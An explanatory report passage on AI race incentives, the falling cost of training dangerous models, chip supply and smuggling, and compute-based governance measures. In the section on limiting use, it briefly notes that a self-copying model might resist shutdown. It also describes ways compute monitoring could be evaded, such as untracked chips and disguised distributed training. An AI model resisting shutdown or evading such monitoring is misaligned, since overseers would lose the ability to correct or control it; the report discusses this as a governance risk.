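| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Without any restraint, the risk is 75%. A lab acting alone that almost stops its capability research lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, while a common rule would lower it by 69. Gan stresses how much less the lab achieves alone, but 18 points is a large reduction for a single company.

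Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own systems. If the rivals stayed at 50%, the risk would still fall to 61%. Their slowing down accounts for the other four points. So in this example restraint spreads to rivals, but only weakly.

Restraint can also backfire. When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But if it was one of many and unlikely to win, its chance also moves closer to even, where a head start helps most, and that is a reason to speed up. If there are N labs in total and one slows down slightly, the reason for caution is stronger when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. In Gan's calibration, the prize is worth three times that value, so a single rival would slow down, two rivals would not react to a small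 change, and three or more would speed up if they weren't already going as fast as they could.

UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors should slow down if one company credibly commits to more safety and less speed. On Gan's account, by contrast, a lab that hopes to lead by example should expect rivals to follow only if there are few of them or the prize is very large.

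In Gan's model, a promise by all the labs to slow down would not hold without enforcement, because each lab would gain by secretly going faster than the agreed speed.

### Safety audits and open publication

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by arriving earlier. It could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. But labs would also put 75% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, leaving less for customers, because the added safety work would make speed less harmful to them. With the same safety share and a common rule on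 speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

Labs respond in much the same way if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would cut the risk to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. The model doesn't cover how well audits would catch dangerous systems, so this result is not a forecast that the Accord will fail.

A more surprising result is that if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances all the labs together, so a lab that speeds up adds to the danger at all of them and brings forward everyone's arrival in the same proportion. It therefore weighs danger against delay exactly as the whole industry would.

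In practice, publication is slower and less complete than in the model. Gan points out that a delay before release restores part of the head start, that private research restores part of the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals can read published findings too. The model also includes only labs. Publishing everything might ease the race among trainers while giving many more people the means to become builders, and a developer would have to weigh the two effects.

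### What these results depend on

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and adjusts the strength of the contest until they do. The calibration is illustrative and does not estimate what real labs will do. The 69 months, the 6% and the effects of adding or restraining labs are outputs of the calculation, so they are no more reliable than its inputs.

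Three results follow from the algebra alone: labs do research faster when they race than under a common rule, each lab requires a larger benefit from a month of delay as more labs join, and complete publication removes both reasons to race. The second result implies that research speeds up as labs join only if V rises with research speed, which is not true for some parameter values.

The sizes of these effects are less certain. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule brings it down to 3.8%, so coordination lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest for the prize then accounts for 44% of the gap instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which Gan can remove the causes. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't settle on a 50% research share, however strong the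 contest is. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

The most important assumption is that safety knowledge accumulates over time. If it didn't, going slower would only mean spending longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development. The 69-month figure is much less credible if safety research makes little progress until the dangerous systems exist.

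### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the game. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead won a prize worth £2 but could lose everything. The probability of that loss was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

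Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the last two groups, and found no difference. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

A stronger pattern appeared in unplanned analyses. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but the effect was no longer significant without players' first-round choices (p = 0.113).

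The copying does harm in a race that has started badly, but it slightly helps restraint, since opponents also responded to Safe choices. Every game had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show what adding a third would do. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas in the theoretical models it threatens everyone.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language models and added versions for three to five players. The two-player game had 60 player records for each of seven models. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The human rate was 56%.

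Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with larger groups, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time. Neither model became steadily less careful as the group grew. Pham and colleagues don't attribute the differences to group size, because they ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

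The wording of the prompt mattered far more. In models tested with a range of assigned personalities, switching from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The claim that extra competitors reduce care therefore rests on theory, with almost no experimental evidence for or against it.

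### What the models leave out

All of these models fix the number of competitors in advance. In reality, a prize attracts new labs, and a lab that falls far behind may give up or merge with another. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers, but their model doesn't include what would make labs agree to one.

In the models of Armstrong and Gan, every lab also has the same attitude to risk, so neither model covers the case of one reckless lab among careful ones. Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep to it, so they can't watch a rival slow down and then decide whether to follow. Gan also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race, although the users who promised to leave OpenAI for Anthropic in September 2026 were reacting to the kind of restraint being modeled.

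The biggest omission from a count of builders is operators, who usually aren't racing to reach a new level of capability. Ten thousand more operators could greatly raise the total risk without giving any of them a new reason to hurry. A slower race among the leading labs would not make operators more careful with a model they already have.

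## The cost of training a dangerous model

A builder that doesn't want to rely on somebody else's model has to pay for a training run. The cost of training a frontier model seems to be rising, while the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance seems to be falling. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

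The two figures are consistent because the frontier figure is the cost of training a better model each year, while the ImageNet figure is the cost of reaching the same level of ability each time. A danger threshold is also a fixed level of ability, so once somebody can reach it, the cost of reaching it should fall too. The number of developers who can afford to train a frontier model may therefore shrink while the number who can afford to train a dangerous one grows.

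### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain both trends with one curve. A developer invests i dollars in computation. Hardware prices determine how many operations b the money buys, so b = f_h(i). The quality of the training methods determines how well the resulting model performs, so p = f_a(b). Together these give

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Any given level of performance then costs less, and more actors can reach it (the access effect). An actor with a fixed budget can also train a better model (the performance effect), and the actors with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first.

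Suppose a capability costs $10 billion to train today and the cost falls tenfold each year. A company that can spend $1 billion on training can afford it after one year, a firm with $10 million after three, and a research group with $100,000 after five. By then the first company can spend 10,000 times what the capability costs, and it has presumably moved on to much stronger models.

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities likewise to appear first at the largest investors and then spread. Overseeing a few companies could therefore deal with the most severe risks for a time. They note an exception for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

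Leading developers' advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves accuracy, and smaller developers have caught up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. A ceiling on dangerous capabilities would remove this protection, one of the main ones against latecomers, because the leaders would no longer have stronger models, though they could still run more copies. Even without a ceiling, some fields may favour the attacker, since a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

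### What the frontier costs

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Spending 3.5 times as much on chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar gives 5.2 times as much computation, which is close to the 5-fold growth.

The cost of the most expensive single training run has grown more slowly recently. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to put it at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That is roughly a doubling each year. Secrecy may explain part of the slowdown, since nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a run whose details the developer withholds.

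Total spending by the leading labs is far larger. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

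Little of this money pays for the final training run of any one model. Labs also spend money on serving customers, and Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, 2026) reports that most of their computing spending goes on experiments. A newcomer that could afford one frontier run could train one model if it already knew exactly what to do, but it could not keep pace with companies that run thousands of trials to find out.

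### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Barnett cites a 3- to 60-fold yearly fall in training computation, a range that combines estimates of different things. The lower figure is the central estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to language models and earlier systems from 2012 to 2023. The 95% interval was 1.5- to 64-fold on updated data. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

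The higher figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which studies models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a capability index, it identifies the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less computation than any before. The slope of a line through those points gives the yearly fall in the computation needed. The median fall is 16-fold and a weighted average is about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

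MIRI's method measures catch-up, or how quickly other developers can match what one has already done. Followers can train on the outputs of existing models, copy known methods and skip approaches that failed. These advantages don't help a leader reach a new capability, so catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. Catch-up is also more relevant to how many developers can build a dangerous model, because it determines when the second, tenth and hundredth can afford to cross a threshold that the first has crossed.

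Both methods have serious weaknesses. Ho concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the 2024 model wrongly assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Drawing lines through a few models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. At that rate, the computation needed for the same performance would fall 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Both methods also rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests.

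*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports estimates of the yearly fall that differ by method. Its main method gives a 6-fold fall. Directly comparing models with similar capabilities gives a central estimate of 10-fold, with individual results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree better: an Epoch AI estimate that the required computation halves every eight months, a guess by Dario Amodei of about 4-fold a year, and a 3-fold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. But the Gundlach estimate is based on the prices users pay to run open models, so it doesn't directly confirm the figure for training. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is now 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

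### Where the savings come from

A ten-fold saving each year is hard to believe if it comes only from better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so it would have to be about a million times as efficient, although the two models' designs aren't that different.

Better data probably explains much of the gain. Developers now filter their training text heavily and write new examples aimed at the skills they want. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the original, which is reasonable when a follower can use a model that someone else has already trained.

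Scale may explain much of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 gives a gain of over 20,000-fold. The study attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Ho finds this plausible but warns that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the result depends on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

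If the finding holds, the headline figures overstate how much small trainers benefit from new methods, because those methods save less at small scales. A cap on the size of training runs would also slow the measured fall in cost, since part of that fall came from making runs bigger. But data improvements may not depend on scale in the same way, and capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that AI systems may take over much of the work of finding better methods, which could make costs fall faster.

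### From $1 billion to $10 million

If the cost of a fixed capability falls g-fold a year, it takes ln R / ln g years to fall by a factor of R. For a model that costs $1 billion to train today, the waiting times are:

| Yearly fall | Until it costs $100 million | Until it costs $10 million | Until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
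| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

These times account only for improvements in methods and data. If chip performance per dollar also keeps rising 49% a year, the 4.2 years fall to 3.1 and the 1.1 years to 1.0.

Suppose only one lab can afford the $1 billion run and it decides not to go ahead. If costs keep falling anyway, developers with $100 million can train the model after 2.1 years in the slow case and seven months in the fast case. The lab's restraint would give governments about two years to prepare in the slow case, but in the fast case they might not have time to draft a law.

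By the same formula, a follower can fall further behind the leader and still build a dangerous model. In this example, the follower always spends $10 million, while the leader spends $1 billion this year and 3.5 times as much next year. If the cost of matching a given model falls 3-fold each year, the follower matches the leader's current model after 4.2 years and next year's model 5.3 years after it appears. The follower's lag has grown by more than a year. But if the current model is already above the danger threshold, the follower still crosses that threshold within 4.2 years, however far ahead the leader has gone.

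### How many have passed the compute thresholds

The training compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked US order, 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively, give a rough way to count the organisations that train such large models. Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to about mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. Judging by the models' names, they come from 12 organisations. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu have two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco have one each. Another 22 models might also have reached 10^25 operations.

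Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is xAI's later Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which brings the total above 10^26 to at most three models from two companies.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, its conservative scenario gave about ten and its aggressive one about 80. The number of known models is well below even the conservative scenario.

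Some of the projection's assumptions seem to have been too high. It assumed that the yearly number of notable models with known training computation would grow by 18%, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models of all kinds in 2025, three fewer than in 2024. Later additions to the database could change that. Bigger training runs are also no longer the only way to improve a model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training, using a smaller model.

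But the known count is probably much too low. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Training these models could easily have taken more than 10^26 operations without outsiders being able to tell. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, the whole site could do 10^26 operations in about two days.

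The number of models trained above a fixed level of computation can grow quickly. Only two models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, and developers released over 40 such models in 2023. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324. But in a typical year since 2010, only about three notable models used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is 11 models that close to the largest run and 235 above 10^26 operations.

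Even these counts understate how many organisations can reach a given capability, because the computation required keeps falling. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023. If the requirement falls 3-fold each year, matching GPT-4 in December 2026 would take about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, and if it falls 10-fold each year, less than 4 × 10^21. DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests within months. It took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, so a 10^25 threshold would not have covered it.

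Barnett concludes that under a treaty based on training computation, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, such a treaty would probably be unworkable. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research if they wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months.

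### What money does not buy

A developer that can pay for a training run may still be unable to carry it out. It also needs people who can split the work across thousands of chips, notice when training goes wrong and know which methods still work at large scale. Barnett says relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and the richest labs compete hard for them. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

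Methods have also become harder to learn from publications. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Secrecy of this kind seems to delay followers by months. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs built their own reasoning models within months of o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that in each of three eras of language models, one lab jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap.

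Good data can be as hard to get as good staff. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on simulated tasks where models learn by trial and error. Careful selection can partly make up for a small budget. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its data was curated and duplicates were removed.

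Developers can get data more cheaply by collecting answers from a rival's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Models trained this way can be weaker than the original. R1 solves 79.8% of the problems on a hard mathematics test, and the smaller models trained on its answers score from 72.6% down to 28.9% as they shrink.

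Ho concludes that all these shortcuts together probably couldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computation, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-model labs face. New methods help rich labs at least as much as poor ones, and rich and poor labs copy each other. Distillation favours the poorer labs, but it probably narrows the gap only several-fold. These limits apply to competing at the frontier, but a builder that only needs to reach a fixed danger threshold can wait for costs to fall further.

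Copying and distillation also depend on another developer training the model first. If the only lab able to train a dangerous model doesn't do so, followers have no outputs to learn from and no proof that such a model is possible, so they may need much longer than the catch-up estimates imply. If the lab trains the model but keeps it private, followers still lack the outputs, though news of its success may encourage them to try. If a second leading lab releases a similar model a few months later, followers can learn from that one instead.

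## Chips as a limit on the number of trainers

Training a model requires buying or renting AI chips, and very few companies supply them. This limits the number of trainers, however many organisations can raise the funds. A government that controls where the chips go can deliberately lower that limit.

### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that does five times as many operations a second counts as five H100-equivalents.) Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. AMD, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips.

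Most of these rivals rely on the same manufacturers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced silicon and packages it with memory. Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that dozens of advanced factories produce the chips. They suggest that governments could halt all production of new AI chips, since rival states could easily check that such large plants had closed. They think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control of existing chips. That seems optimistic given how fast training costs fall.

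Chip ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their computing power from a few cloud companies, which could in principle stop either of them from training.

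Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by counting workloads. The chip-based estimate includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services, but is still only about half of what Google owns.

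### How many labs the chips could supply

Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Dividing that by the amount each leading lab used, as Epoch AI estimates it, gives a rough ceiling on the number of such labs:

| Lab | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Labs of this size the world's chips could supply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11 |
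| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 12 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 16 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 20 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 32 |

The real number is lower, because companies also use AI chips for advertising, search and much else. The estimates are also rough, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

A shortage of chips limits how many labs can keep up with the frontier much more than it limits how many could do one large training run. If one frontier run takes 100,000 H100s, the world had enough chips for 200 such runs at once.

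The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. After another year of growth at these rates, there would be enough chips for 34 labs of OpenAI's 2025 size, but only eight of its new size. If a lab of the 2025 size is large enough to build dangerous agents, the relevant limit is 34.

### Chips that nobody tracks

Barnett describes a plan for enforcing a limit on training computation in which governments gather every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. The plan fails if enough chips go untracked. Barnett stresses that the absolute number of missing chips matters more than the share, because a country could account for 95% of its chips and still have enough left over for a large secret training run. He considers losing track of chips difficult to reverse. Cheating on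 the monitors inside a known data centre is easier to correct, because inspectors can insist that the owner disconnect the chips.

Smuggling has already made many chips hard to track. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. It is also slightly more than SpaceXAI used, so the smuggled chips could equip another frontier lab if somebody gathered them in one place.

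The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips reported in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumes could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

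Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Many individual deals are small. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought over about seven months, and one dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Purchases this small don't give a buyer enough chips to train a frontier model. But US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for a frontier training run if most of it reached one buyer.

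Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. He wants new chips to report their location and to stop working if they can't. Barnett and colleagues put that technology in their lowest category of readiness, for tools that lack a working prototype, whereas tracking shipments through manufacturers is ready now.

### Production outside the present supply chain

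New chip factories beyond the reach of existing controls would also raise the limit on the number of trainers, and Barnett rates this as difficult to reverse too. He considers it easier to prevent than the spread of chips already sold, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

China's Huawei is the main test of whether chip supply limits the number of trainers. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Memory limits Huawei's production most. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's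 own supply of that memory in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of Chinese AI chips will matter more. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese replacements will arrive before 2030. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then.

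These comparisons with Nvidia show that China is far from matching American computing power, but it could reach a fixed danger threshold without doing so. Huawei's production for 2026 alone exceeds all the computing power SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs entirely on Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform as many operations in about six months as it took to train xAI's Grok 4. Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower, but independent supply already seems sufficient for at least one trainer to reach the level of mid-2025.

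### Training spread over many small sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit together. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and occasionally merges its changes with the others'. An ordinary internet connection may be enough for this, and no single site has to be large enough to attract attention. Barnett rates this as hard to reverse and notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods.

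The known training runs over the internet used far less compute than frontier runs. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect coordinated in 2024, had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B, the largest run of its kind when it appeared in early 2026, had 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^22 operations for INTELLECT-1 and 4.8 × 10^23 for Covenant-72B. Grok 4 took about a thousand times as many operations as Covenant-72B.

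The gap is less reassuring for a fixed level of capability. Covenant-72B used more computation than it would now take to match GPT-4, even if the requirement falls only threefold each year. But to match GPT-4, its organisers would also have needed the best data and methods, and participants working in secret would have to avoid the publicity that helps such projects find chips.

Barnett suggests that governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for the pattern of data transfers that distributed training produces. But a competent developer might disguise that pattern, and a lower size threshold for monitoring would mean inspecting many more ordinary businesses.

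### Dangerous training on small clusters

Efficiency gains could eventually make both smuggling and distributed training unnecessary. Suppose governments leave clusters of up to 1,000 H100s unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 40 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. If the computation needed for the same capability falls tenfold each year, two years of progress would cut this to about five months. If it falls threefold each year, the run would still take more than four years after the same two years of progress.

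Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. Barnett gives the same rating to a wholly new approach to AI, and to ways of making a model more capable by running it for longer. Barnett suggests enforcing restrictions on research by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, but that would do little once AI systems can do the research.

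### Limiting training and limiting use

If a dangerous model is built despite these measures, governments have far more places to watch. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents could form at most 200 clusters big enough for a frontier training run. Eight H100-equivalents might be enough to run the finished model, and the world's supply could form 2.5 million clusters of that size.

Monitoring those small clusters would also require closer checks on what they do. Barnett describes two options: detecting forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or checking that chips run only approved models. Barnett and colleagues judge that not even a prototype is ready for monitoring consumer computers. If the model can do AI research, its users could also undermine the limit on training, because they could find more efficient training methods without a large training run of their own.

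A limit on training is also easier to accept politically, since people can keep using the models they already have. Shutting down a model that businesses depend on would hurt them immediately, and a model that could copy itself to new servers might resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures such as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would always work.

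### The US rule on remote access

Until recently, Chinese developers could avoid controls on importing Nvidia chips by renting them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop developers from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

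*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many could do just under 10^25 operations in a year, and could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. The rule therefore blocks frontier training runs on rented chips but still allows some smaller runs that are useful.

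Data centres that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to split a training run among small sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally removes an export classification for AI model weights that was part of a 2025 regulation the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

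The Chinese lab Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This worst-case forecast came a week after the rule took effect. Even in that case, Moonshot would continue to train models, but more slowly.

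Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, has missed its November target for a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and one source said the rule could push the release into 2027. But the source blamed part of the existing delay on American labs' safeguards against distillation, so chips aren't the only cause. Z.AI meanwhile released a model a quarter of that size, which it says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, better design is partly making up for the chip shortage.

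### Whether controls speed up independent supply

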